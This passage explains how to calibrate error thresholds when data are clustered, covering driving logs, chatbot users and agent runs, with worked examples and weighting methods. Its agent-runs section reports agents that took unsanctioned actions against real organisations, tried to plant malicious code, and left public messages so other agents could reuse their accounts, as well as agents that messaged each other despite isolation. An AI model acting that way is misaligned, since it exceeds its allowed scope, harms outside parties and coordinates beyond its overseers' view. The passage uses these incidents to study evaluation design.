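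### Effective sample size is not a guarantee

Knowing the spread of realised coverage does not tell the operator that a particular threshold reaches 90%. Nor can the operator put 926 into a formula for independent scores and claim the guarantee that goes with it. Noonan keeps the two apart and gives a separate bound, which holds for any number of independent trips and any dependence within them. To have realised coverage of at least $p$ with confidence $1-\eta$, the operator raises the target by

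$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2b}}$$

when all $b$ trips have the same length. For 200 trips and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 8.7 points, whatever the number of frames. Compare three ways to aim for 90% realised coverage with 95% confidence:

| Method | Threshold | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation with 926 effective frames | about the 91.6th percentile of all frames | many trips, and a correct indicator correlation |
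| One random frame per trip | 188th smallest of 200 | independent trips |
| Noonan's bound | 9,867th smallest of 10,000 | independent trips |

Keeping only 200 frames, 2% of the total, gives a tighter guarantee here than Noonan's bound, because the exact Beta law applies to those frames. At a 5% miss level, the bound requires a quantile level above 100%, so the threshold is infinite. A 1% miss level would require about 15,000 trips.

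The operator also has to estimate the indicator correlation, and for this the number of trips matters more than the number of frames. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) notes that if the number of clusters is fixed, the usual clustered variance estimate does not converge to the right value, no matter how many observations each cluster has. It quotes rules of thumb that call for between 20 and 42 clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues are more cautious, warning that tests based on clustered standard errors may reject far too often in finite samples.

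To estimate the design effect with Noonan's estimator, the operator counts the misses (frames above the threshold) in each trip and divides the variance of the 200 counts by $mp(1-p)$, the variance for independent frames. Here $m$ is the number of frames per trip and $p$ is the miss rate. With 50 frames per trip and 90% coverage, the average count is 5 and the divisor is 4.5, so a measured variance of 48.6 would give a design effect of 10.8. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 7, most trips have few or no misses, and a handful with very many determine the variance. If the miss rates of trips follow a Beta distribution, the design effect has a standard error of about 18% when estimated from 200 trips and about 80% when estimated from ten.

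### What would settle the question for a given fleet

Whether an operator can use frames instead of trips depends on what the threshold needs to do. If the operator wants to be 95% sure that realised coverage is at least 88%, using the plain 90% threshold, then by the normal approximation 10,000 frames are enough when the design effect is at most about 16, which corresponds to an indicator correlation of at most 0.31. The design effect estimated from 200 trips is 10.8, and adding two standard errors gives 14.7, so the frames are enough. If the same estimate had come from ten trips of 1,000 frames, its error would be far too large to tell whether they were.

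An operator can check this without any formula by repeating Noonan's document experiment on the fleet's own logs. The operator draws 200 trips at random with replacement, computes the threshold, records its coverage on the whole log, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the trips are independent of each other, the spread of the recorded coverages reflects any dependence within them.

If the spread is too wide, the operator has to choose between more trips and more frames per trip. Let a trip cost $c_t$ to record and a frame $c_f$ to label. For a fixed budget, the spread is smallest with

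$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_f}\cdot\frac{1-\rho_I}{\rho_I}}$$

frames per trip. If a trip costs as much as labelling 100 frames and the indicator correlation is 0.2, that is 20 frames. The money spent on 200 trips with 50 frames each would pay for 250 trips with 20 each, and raise the effective sample size from 926 to about 1,040 with half as many labelled frames. A lower correlation favours more frames, and at 0.01 the best number is about 100.

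At a miss level of 0.1%, these calculations are no longer enough. The variance formula holds for a fixed level and many trips, but here only about ten of the 10,000 frames exceed the threshold. A correlation estimated from 200 trips also leaves out any cause of misses that did not occur on those trips. If a camera fault spoils every frame on one trip in 200, there is a 37% chance that none of the 200 recorded trips has it. The operator would then see misses scattered evenly over the trips, conclude that frames are nearly independent, and set a threshold meant to miss one frame in 1,000 that actually misses at least one in 200. Labelling every frame in the log would not reveal the fault, so the operator needs to record more trips or reproduce such faults deliberately.

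## Which units are independent in driving logs, conversations and agent runs

The calculations so far have treated the fleet operator's 200 trips as independent, but they may not be if 10 vehicles made them in 2 towns. A vehicle with a misaligned camera may misjudge distances on all its trips, and a town with narrow streets may be hard for every vehicle. The operator can allow for this by counting vehicles or towns as units, but going from trips to vehicles to towns leaves fewer units each time, which raises the smallest miss level the data can support under the $1/(n+1)$ limit.

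| Unit | Number | Smallest miss level |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Trip | 200 | 0.5% |
| Vehicle | 10 | 9% |
| Town | 2 | 33% |

A margin that may fail in one town out of three is no use to a car, so the operator has a strong incentive to stop at a lower level. But even a weak correlation at a higher level can do a lot of damage. Suppose each vehicle made 20 trips in a single town, with five vehicles per town. Each frame then shares its trip with 49 other frames, its vehicle but not its trip with 950, and only its town with 4,000. Adding up covariances as in the ordinary design effect gives

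$$1+49\,\rho_{\text{trip}}+950\,\rho_{\text{vehicle}}+4{,}000\,\rho_{\text{town}},$$

where each $\rho$ is the indicator correlation between two frames that share that level but no lower one. A correlation of 0.2 within trips and none above gives the earlier design effect of 10.8, or 926 effective frames. If frames from different trips of one vehicle have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 20.3 and the frames are worth 493. If the town causes that 0.01, so that different vehicles in the same town share it, the design effect is 60.3 and the frames are worth 166, fewer than the number of trips. A correlation of 0.01 is easy to overlook.

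### Levels that a claim can hold fixed

The operator can sometimes choose a unit below the highest level of clustering. A level matters if future data will come from clusters at that level that are absent from the calibration data. If the ten vehicles are the whole fleet and will keep driving in the same two towns, a new trip comes from the same mixture as the recorded ones. The misaligned camera then affects calibration trips and new trips at the same rate, so trips can be the unit even though trips by the same vehicle are similar. The guarantee for new trips no longer applies once the operator buys an eleventh vehicle or starts operating in a third town.

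An analysis usually has to treat the software version as fixed. If the whole fleet runs the same version, the log contains only one cluster at the version level, and no analysis of it can show how the next version will perform. Engineers can recalibrate after each update and limit their claims to that version, just as testers of safety software restart their count after a repair.

### How public driving data sets are cut and split

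Dependence between scenes can survive a careful split, as in the widely used data sets nuScenes and Argoverse 2. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) describes both. nuScenes has 1,000 sequences of about 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with two labelled frames a second. Argoverse 2 has 1,000 annotated sequences of 15 seconds on average from six US cities, with ten labelled frames a second. The makers of both data sets kept each sequence whole when they divided the data into training, validation and test sets, so neighbouring frames are always in the same set.

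However, the original nuScenes and Argoverse 2 splits do not separate training, validation and test data by location. nuScenes covers about 5 square kilometres and Argoverse 2 about 17, so the cars drove the same streets many times. The researchers measured how many validation and test frames lie within 5 metres of a training frame, then made a new split by location.

| Frames within 5 metres of a training frame | nuScenes validation | nuScenes test | Argoverse 2 validation | Argoverse 2 test |
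|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 79.4% | 85.5% | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| New split by location | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overlap matters a lot for online mapping, the task of drawing lane dividers, road edges and crossings from the car's current camera images. One model trained on the original split drew a road edge that was completely hidden in the images, apparently because it had memorised the street. The researchers then retrained several models on the new split, and again on splits that held out whole cities or districts. The table shows the mean average precision of MapTRv2, one of the best models. This score out of 100 measures how well the drawn map matches the real one.

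| | Original split | New streets, same cities | New cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

An engineer who calibrated a mapping model on the original nuScenes validation set would therefore mostly be measuring errors on memorised streets, so the threshold would probably be much too small on other streets. These scores measure accuracy, not coverage. The test locations also changed from split to split, so part of each drop may come from harder places. The right level also depends on the task. Splitting by sequence is reasonable for detecting other cars, since those have usually moved by the time the test car returns.

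Extra frames from the same streets helped the models on those streets but barely helped elsewhere. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the nuScenes training sequences raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original validation set, but by at most 0.7 points when the data were split by location. The frame count also exaggerates how much ground a data set covers, because cars waiting at a junction record the same view repeatedly. Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many frames as nuScenes, but on a grid of 60-metre squares, its frames fall in only 1.7 times as many squares.

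Cities seem to matter too. For Argoverse 2, the researchers held out Pittsburgh, then Miami, then the four remaining cities together. All four models they tested did worst on the four remaining cities (MapTRv2 scored 40.5, against 48.8 and 47.2), although that test had the largest training set. Its 110,000 frames came from only two cities, while the other two training sets each had 101,000 frames from five. The four smaller cities may also be harder. If the six cities are the units, the lowest miss level Argoverse 2 can support is 14%.

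Real logs also have levels that cross instead of nesting. Suppose the ten vehicles each made one trip on each of the same 20 days. Trips by one vehicle share a camera, and trips on one day share the weather. Every trip is then linked to every other through some vehicle and some day, so the trips can't be divided into independent clusters. To test a margin for a new vehicle on a new day, the operator can hold out one vehicle and four days, and test on that vehicle's four trips on those days. The operator then calibrates on the 144 trips that share neither the vehicle nor the days, and has to leave out the remaining 52, which share one or the other.

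### Conversations, users and templates

Messages in a conversation depend on one another, so an operator might count conversations instead. This may not be enough, because one person can have many conversations. The largest public log, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), gathered a million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their chats, and has since grown to more than four million. It required no login, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes, and identifies people only by a hashed IP address.

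WildChat conversations look almost independent at first sight. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,743,336 conversations from 2,641,054 users, counting each address as one user. Nearly 95% of users had a single conversation, around 99% had fewer than ten, and the average was 1.8. Only 837 users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

The average is misleading because the standard deviation was 247.9. In the design effect for clusters of unequal size, the average cluster size weights each user by the number of their conversations, which here gives

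$$\tilde m=1.8+\frac{247.9^2}{1.8}\approx 34{,}000.$$

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value, so at least one address must have contributed 34,000 conversations or more. If conversations from the same address have an indicator correlation of just 0.01, the design effect is about 340, and the 4.7 million conversations carry as much information as about 14,000 independent ones. (This is a rough figure, because the formula assumes that no single cluster dominates the data.)

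Many of the largest addresses are probably shared networks. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or had more than 161 conversations. The filter excluded 3,099 addresses (about one in 600) and 677,000 conversations (about a fifth of the original total). With at most 161 conversations per address, a within-address correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of at most 2.6.

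An address can also misidentify users. If several unrelated people share an address, the analyst treats them as one cluster and loses some sample size, but the clusters can still be independent. If one person uses a phone and a home computer on different networks, the analyst counts that person as two independent users, which can break the guarantee. Some of the 95% with a single conversation may be people who also appear under another address.

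The same program can also appear under many addresses. Later parts of WildChat contain huge spikes in conversations and addresses, which Hicke and Tomlinson trace to many prompts with identical templates for jobs such as translation. They therefore analysed only conversations from before September 2024. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing chat logs, shows a separate cluster of WildChat conversations that generate prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A chatbot that mishandles a template will probably do so for everyone who uses that template, so an operator should put conversations with nearly identical prompts into one cluster, whoever sent them.

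There is good evidence that one person's conversations resemble each other. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot for up to six months in 2024. Users' messages grew only 6–10% more complex, and the share of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. Differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times larger and present from the start. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening prompts of about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 WildChat users. People settled on a way of phrasing requests within a few conversations, and wording from their early prompts recurred 5 to 50 times more often.

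These studies measure how people write and don't measure how often the chatbot makes errors. A user with fixed habits could still encounter errors at random. But if errors depend on phrasing or the kind of task, fixed habits will make them cluster by user.

Users are better identified in the data from Karnam and colleagues, who asked 300 people to request their own ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contain 825,672 prompt-reply pairs in 138,231 conversations. The smallest miss level is 0.0007% with conversations as units and 0.33% with users as units, about 460 times as high.

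Even users may not be the highest level that matters. During the Copilot study, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute such changes mainly to new users with different habits, because existing users changed little. People who joined in April are therefore not exchangeable with people who joined in September. An operator could detect this by holding out everyone who joined after a certain date, but not by holding out randomly chosen users, because both groups would then contain early and late joiners.

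### Agent runs that share state

Errors within an agent's run depend on one another, so evaluators often treat each run as one unit. Separate runs are independent only if nothing passes from one to another, and recent incidents show that this condition does not always hold.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and had access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

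| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

An agent misbehaved in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%, and the share for Mythos 5 was 21%. Dividing the 19 cases by the 122 runs gives 16%, which counts some runs more than once. AISI says the cases "were not separate incidents" and came primarily from one agent's sustained activity.

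Even the ten misbehaving runs are not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, offering to work with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. A number of runs also shared a cause, because a mistake in the task's set-up led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. If the 122 runs were independent and alike, the 95% interval for the rate of misbehaving runs would be roughly 4% to 15%. The shared files and shared mistake make the real uncertainty larger, by an amount that can't be calculated from the counts alone.

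METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during an evaluation, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Their runs were therefore not independent.

When runs share state, a test with no harmful runs can be much less reassuring than it looks. Suppose an evaluator launches 100 runs one after another, and each agent has a 1% chance of starting some harmful activity by itself. The first agent to do so leaves instructions behind, and every later agent then has a 50% chance of joining in. On average, 19% of the runs are harmful, but 37% of such batches contain no harmful run because no agent starts. An evaluator who sees one of these clean batches and applies the rule for independent runs will report an upper limit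 of 3%. That limit is correct for an isolated agent, whose rate is 1%, but far below the 19% average for agents that can find each other's instructions.

Evaluators can prevent some dependence between agent runs by design. If they wipe all files and accounts after each run and give agents nowhere to leave anything for others, they have a non-statistical reason to treat runs as independent. An agent with open internet access can leave things where the evaluators cannot wipe them. In that case the safer unit is the batch, meaning all runs that could have reached the same places, and the lowest miss level that ten batches can support is 9%.

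### Choosing a level by holding out clusters

Where design doesn't settle the matter, the operator can look for dependence one level at a time:

1. List the levels at which future data will bring new clusters, from the lowest to the highest.
2. Mark each frame as a miss or not at the threshold in use, and estimate the indicator correlation at each level. To see whether a correlation could be due to chance, shuffle whole clusters from the level below. For vehicles, this means reassigning complete trips to vehicles at random and recomputing the correlation many times.
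3. At each level, hold out one cluster at a time, compute the threshold from the rest, and measure its coverage on the held-out cluster. The model must not have been trained on the held-out cluster, or it will have the same advantage as the mapping models on familiar streets.
4. Compare the coverage with the result of holding out clusters one level lower.
5. Use as the unit the lowest level above which neither the correlations nor the coverage show any further dependence.

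For example, suppose that errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre in town A and between 0 and 2 metres in town B, that vehicles within a town don't differ, and that sampling error is negligible. The results at a 10% miss level are as follows.

| Held out each time | Average coverage | Coverage in town A | Coverage in town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 89.9% | 100% | 80% |
| One vehicle | 88.8% | 100% | 78% |
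| One town | 72.5% | 100% | 45% |

The drop at the last step shows that towns matter. If the operator plans to expand to other towns, the procedure uses the town as the unit, and two towns can support a miss level no lower than 33%.

Average coverage can hide dependence at levels with many clusters, as the analysis of pooling showed, so the operator should check how much coverage varies between held-out clusters. With 50 frames per trip, the standard deviation of coverage across trips is about 4 points if the frames are independent and about 14 if the coverage indicators within a trip have a correlation of 0.2.

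The mapping results show that the procedure can fail to find a level at which dependence stops. On Argoverse 2, holding out streets lowered MapTRv2's score by about 10 points, and holding out cities lowered it by another 10. The data has no level above cities to try.

### Too few clusters at the top

A more serious weakness is that the procedure cannot rule out dependence when a level has few clusters. Suppose that miss rates across towns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Two randomly chosen towns will then differ by less than 2 points about 22% of the time, and an operator who sees such a small difference will probably conclude that towns don't matter.

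The table gives a 95% upper confidence limit on how much larger the true standard deviation is than the observed one. We again assume that miss rates are normally distributed, and we ignore sampling error within clusters.

| Level | Clusters | Upper limit on the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | 200 | 1.1 times the observed value |
| Vehicle | 10 | 1.6 times |
| Town | 2 | 16 times |

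If the miss rates in the two towns are 9.5% and 10.5%, the observed standard deviation between towns is 0.7 points, but the true standard deviation could be as high as 11 points. Recording more trips in the same two towns would not lower this limit.

Shuffling vehicles between towns has the same problem when there are few vehicles. Ten vehicles can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.8%. Four vehicles can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value can't fall below 33%, however large the difference between the towns.

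The procedure also favors operators with little data. An operator with two towns will probably find no dependence between trips in the same town and use trips as the unit, which allows a miss level as low as 0.5%. An operator with 30 towns is more likely to find the dependence and would then have to use towns as the unit, which allows a miss level no lower than 3%. To avoid this, an operator could calculate the design effect from the upper limit on the correlation instead of treating an undetected correlation as zero. With two towns, the effective sample size would then usually be close to zero.

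The operator therefore has to argue that the towns don't matter, or collect different data. For example, the operator might argue that the perception model uses only laser distance measurements, which should not depend on a town's architecture. Such an argument can be wrong in ways that nobody thought to check. The sequence-based split of nuScenes looked safe because no scene appeared on both sides, and researchers found the problem only when they compared the cars' positions.

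Spreading the same 200 trips over 20 towns, ten in each, would lower the limit with towns as units from 33% to 4.8%. It would also lower the upper limit on the variation between towns from 16 times the observed value to about 1.4 times. Swapping vehicles between towns during the recording would help separate the effect of a vehicle from that of a town, which is impossible if every vehicle stays in one town.

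## Which population a percentage describes when trips and users differ in size

An operator who knows which units are independent must still decide how much each one should count. Some trips last five minutes and others several hours, and some people send a chatbot one message while others send thousands. If the model fails more often on long trips or for heavy users, the same log can yield several correct failure rates that differ widely, depending on how trips or users are weighted.

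### One log and three failure rates

Suppose a log contains 100 conversations. Ninety have 5 messages each, and the chatbot has a 1% chance of failing on each message. The other ten have 100 messages each, and the chance of failure is 10% per message. Failures on different messages are independent.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all messages fail? | (450 × 1% + 1,000 × 10%) / 1,450 | 7.2% |
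| What is the average failure rate per conversation? | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% | 1.9% |
| What share of conversations contain a failure? | 0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) | 14.4% |

The long conversations are a tenth of all conversations but contain 69% of the messages, so the first answer is much higher than the second.

Counting by user also gives different numbers. If one person wrote all ten long conversations and 90 different people wrote the short ones, the average failure rate per user is 1.1%, and 5.9% of users see at least one failure.

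The figures per conversation also depend on where the chat application ends one conversation and starts the next. If it opened a new conversation after every fifth message, the ten long conversations would become 200 short ones. The average rate per conversation would rise from 1.9% to 7.2%, and the share of conversations with a failure from 14.4% to 29.8%, even though the chatbot's answers were the same. The rate per message and the two figures per user would not change.

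### Informative cluster size

Statisticians call cluster size informative when it is related to the outcome. Dental studies are a standard example. People with bad gum disease have often lost teeth, so a tooth picked at random from all the teeth in a study tends to come from a healthier mouth than a tooth picked from a randomly chosen patient.

Let $N$ be a conversation's number of messages and $p$ its failure rate. The rate over all messages is

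$$\frac{\mathbb E[Np]}{\mathbb E[N]}=\mathbb E[p]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,p)}{\mathbb E[N]}.$$

The first term on the right is the average rate per conversation, 1.9% in the example. The second, 5.3 percentage points, is the covariance between length and failure rate divided by the average length of 14.5 messages. If length and failure rate are uncorrelated, the two rates agree even when conversations differ greatly in length.

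The share of conversations with a failure depends on their length even when the failure rate per message doesn't. If the chatbot failed on 1% of messages in every conversation, the first two rates would both be 1%, but 10.8% of conversations would contain a failure, because longer conversations have more chances for one.

### What each calibration method controls

Now suppose that a failure means a score above some threshold. Pooled calibration uses the share of all messages above the threshold, which is 7.2%. Hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP) gives each conversation the same total weight, which makes the rate 1.9%. Scoring each conversation by its worst message gives 14.4%. If the log were large enough to ignore sampling error, three analysts who each used one of these methods with its corresponding miss level would choose the same threshold.

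In practice the analysts are more likely to ask for the same miss level and get different thresholds. Keep the mix of conversations, but let the scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in short conversations and between 0 and 2 in long ones. These are the results at a 10% miss level:

| Method | Threshold | Share of all messages missed | Average share missed per conversation | Conversations with a miss |
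|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled messages | 1.71 | 10% | 1.5% | 10% |
| HCP | 0.95 | 38% | 10% | 31% |
| Worst message per conversation | 1.00 | 34% | 5% | 10% |

Here, a third of all messages can be missed under a requirement that allows misses in 10% of conversations, even though covering whole conversations is usually thought to be the strictest of the three requirements. Every long conversation contains a miss, but only 10% of conversations are long, so the requirement is still met. The rule that covering whole episodes also covers the average step holds only when each episode has the same weight.

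HCP bounds the average miss rate per trip, which equals the share of all driving time missed only if trip length and miss rate are uncorrelated.

Informative sizes affect the sample-size formulas too. Noonan warns that they can change both the variance and the population that a pooled row represents.

### Where the assumptions about size fail

Dunn and colleagues assume that the analyst fixes the cluster sizes before collecting data. This suits a study that takes 100 measurements from every patient, but it doesn't suit trip data, because passengers decide how long their trips are. Lee and colleagues make a weaker assumption. Their method, HCP, allows long conversations to be harder than short ones, but it still requires the new cluster, including its size, to be exchangeable with the calibration clusters.

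The way the operator picks the new cluster can break this assumption. Suppose the operator calibrates on trips drawn at random from the log, then checks the margin on whichever cars are on the road at noon. If trips start at a steady rate through the day, a two-hour trip is 24 times as likely as a five-minute one to be under way at noon, so the check over-represents long trips. Sampling messages from a chatbot's live traffic has the same effect. In the example, 69% of the sampled messages would come from long conversations, and a threshold that HCP had set for a 1.9% miss rate would miss 7.2% of the sampled messages.

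Recording can also break the assumption. If a car's recorder stops after 30 minutes, the log contains only the first half hour of longer trips, while new trips run to the end.

Generalized HCP, which also uses a cluster's first few observations, requires that the calibration clusters' sizes be unrelated to their distributions. Suppose the operator recruits testers, asks each for six messages, and wants to predict something about the sixth after seeing five. The method calibrates on conversations with more than five messages, which in the example are the ten long ones. The margin will be too wide because a typical tester resembles the people who wrote the short conversations. It would be too narrow if long conversations went better than short ones.

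Mallick and colleagues tested this weakness by correlating group size with a hidden group effect, at correlations of up to 0.75. Coverage ranged from 89.1% (with a standard error of one percentage point) to 96%, against a target of 90%. But this was a mild test, because group sizes followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 25, so most groups had between 15 and 35 members. Conversation counts per user vary far more than that, and we can't tell from this experiment how the method would perform on them.

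### Drawing one observation from each cluster

An analyst who wants each conversation to count equally can use the method that Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed in *Within-cluster resampling* (2001). It draws one observation at random from every cluster, analyses the draws with ordinary methods for independent data, and averages the results over many repetitions. In the example, each repetition uses 100 messages, 90 of them from short conversations, and the average failure rate approaches 1.9% as repetitions increase.

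Weighting is a simpler way to describe the same population. *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference* (Pavlou, Seaman and Copas, 2013) distinguishes the population of all cluster members from that of typical members of typical clusters. A standard regression method for clustered data describes all members if it treats observations as independent, and typical members if it also weights each observation by the inverse of its cluster's size.

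Conformal prediction has counterparts to both approaches. Dunn and colleagues' method of subsampling once is a single round of within-cluster resampling. HCP weights each observation by the inverse of its cluster's size, with an allowance for the new cluster.

One observation per cluster isn't enough to estimate how similar the members of a cluster are. In *Within-cluster resampling for multilevel models under informative cluster size*, Lee, Kim and Skinner (2019) therefore draw a fixed number from each cluster, which still removes the information in the cluster sizes. A fleet operator could estimate the indicator correlation, with every trip weighted equally, from two random frames per trip.

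Resampling and inverse-size weights are the wrong tools for an operator who wants the 7.2%, because they remove the extra weight that long conversations should have.

### Survey weights

Survey statisticians routinely convert between populations, because they often sample some people more heavily than others on purpose. Wieczorek (2023), in *Design-based conformal prediction*, brings their weights into conformal prediction. He assumes that the analyst draws calibration units independently from a finite population, with known but possibly unequal probabilities, and that the new unit is equally likely to be any member of the population. Each unit gets a weight $w_i$ equal to one over its probability of being drawn. The threshold is the smallest $t$ with

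$$\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w_i\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i+w_{\text{new}}\Big),$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight that the new unit would have had in the sample. Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$.

In one of Wieczorek's illustrations, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the new unit has weight 3. The five weights total 13, and 75% of that is 9.75. The accumulated weights of the scores are 4, 7, 9 and 10, which first reach 9.75 at the score 4, so the threshold is 4. Without the new unit's weight, the threshold would have been 3.

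The same formula gives a guarantee over all messages. Suppose the operator draws 100 conversations independently from a large log, then one random message from each. A message in a 100-message conversation is 20 times less likely to be drawn than one in a 5-message conversation, so its weight is 20 times as large. Each message's weight can be the length of its conversation. If the sample has 90 conversations of 5 messages and 10 of 100 messages, the weights add up to 1,450.

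This guarantee needs much more data than the sample size suggests. For a new message in a long conversation, the weight at infinity is 100 out of 1,550, so the smallest miss level is 6.5%, compared with 1% for 100 equally weighted messages. The operator also has to know how long the new conversation will be, which is easy when auditing finished conversations but usually impossible while a conversation is still in progress.

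Wieczorek tested the method on 6,153 California schools. He repeatedly drew 200 schools with probability proportional to enrolment and built 80% prediction intervals for a school's academic score. Without weights, the intervals covered about 76% of all schools. When he predicted enrolment instead, unweighted intervals covered about 94%. Weighted intervals had coverage within one percentage point of 80% in both cases. Ignoring the sampling can make intervals too narrow or too wide, depending on how the sampling relates to the quantity predicted.

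His result does not extend to samples that keep every message from each sampled conversation, because messages from one conversation are not independent draws. For clusters drawn with equal probability, he uses the methods of Dunn and colleagues instead, and he leaves clusters drawn with unequal probabilities to further research. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers sampling within selected clusters, but only for simplified versions of real survey designs.

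Wieczorek also suggests choosing the weights to suit the claim. A health forecaster might want coverage across people or across doctor visits, and could get coverage across visits by weighting each person by their tendency to visit the doctor.

### Signs of suicidal planning, by user and by message

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of a mental health crisis, and gives each estimate both by user and by message.

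| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for messages uses a broader definition than the one for users, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Under the narrower definition, the share of messages could only be lower, so the real gap between counting by user and counting by message is probably more than threefold.

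The other two rows use one definition each, and their ratios, about 7 and 5, show how concentrated the messages are. If a share $u$ of users is affected, each affected user sends an average of $f$ messages a week that show signs, and the average user sends $M$ messages a week of any kind, then the share of messages that show signs is $uf/M$. For psychosis or mania, $f/M$ is about 1/7, so if the average user sent 20 messages a week, an affected user would send about three that showed signs. This estimate is imprecise because a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding.

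A share of weekly users is a rate per episode, where each episode is one person's week. Like the share of conversations with a failure, it grows with the length of the episode. If the same people were active every week, the monthly share would be at least as high as the weekly share, and probably higher.

False alarms also affect the message and user percentages differently. OpenAI warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot, and that its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. Suppose a detector checks single messages and wrongly flags 0.001% of them at random, and the average user sends 20 messages a week. If 0.01% of all messages are flagged, a tenth of those flags would be false. But the false alarms would affect 0.02% of users that week, more than a quarter of the total if 0.07% of users are flagged.

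Checking single messages can also miss cases because, as OpenAI says in a later post, a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. For such cases, the conversation is a better unit to label than the message, whatever the weighting.

The choice of percentage affects how large the problem looks. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the 0.15% by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people a week. Converting the 0.05% of messages to a number of people would require knowing how many such messages each person sends.

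### Who bears the harm, and how often

One dangerous reply may be enough to harm a person in a suicidal crisis, so an operator should count the people who receive at least one. Dividing by all messages would dilute the rate with millions of requests for recipes and code, and the rate would fall whenever other users sent more messages, even though people in crisis were no safer.

If the chatbot translates business letters, each mistake wastes someone's time or money, and ten mistakes waste about ten times as much as one. The failure rate per message is then the right basis for estimating the total loss, but it doesn't show how the failures are spread across users. In the example where one person wrote all ten long conversations, that person receives 96% of the failures. An operator who owes every customer the same quality of service should also look at the average failure rate per user and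 at the heavy user's 10% failure rate.

In driving, people affected by the same car can need different percentages. A passenger deciding whether to get in needs the risk for trips of similar length. People who live along the route bear a risk that adds up over all the cars that pass, so a long trip through town should count for more than a short one in their percentage. A city deciding whether to admit the fleet should weight by distance or time on its streets, even if the operator reports a percentage of trips.
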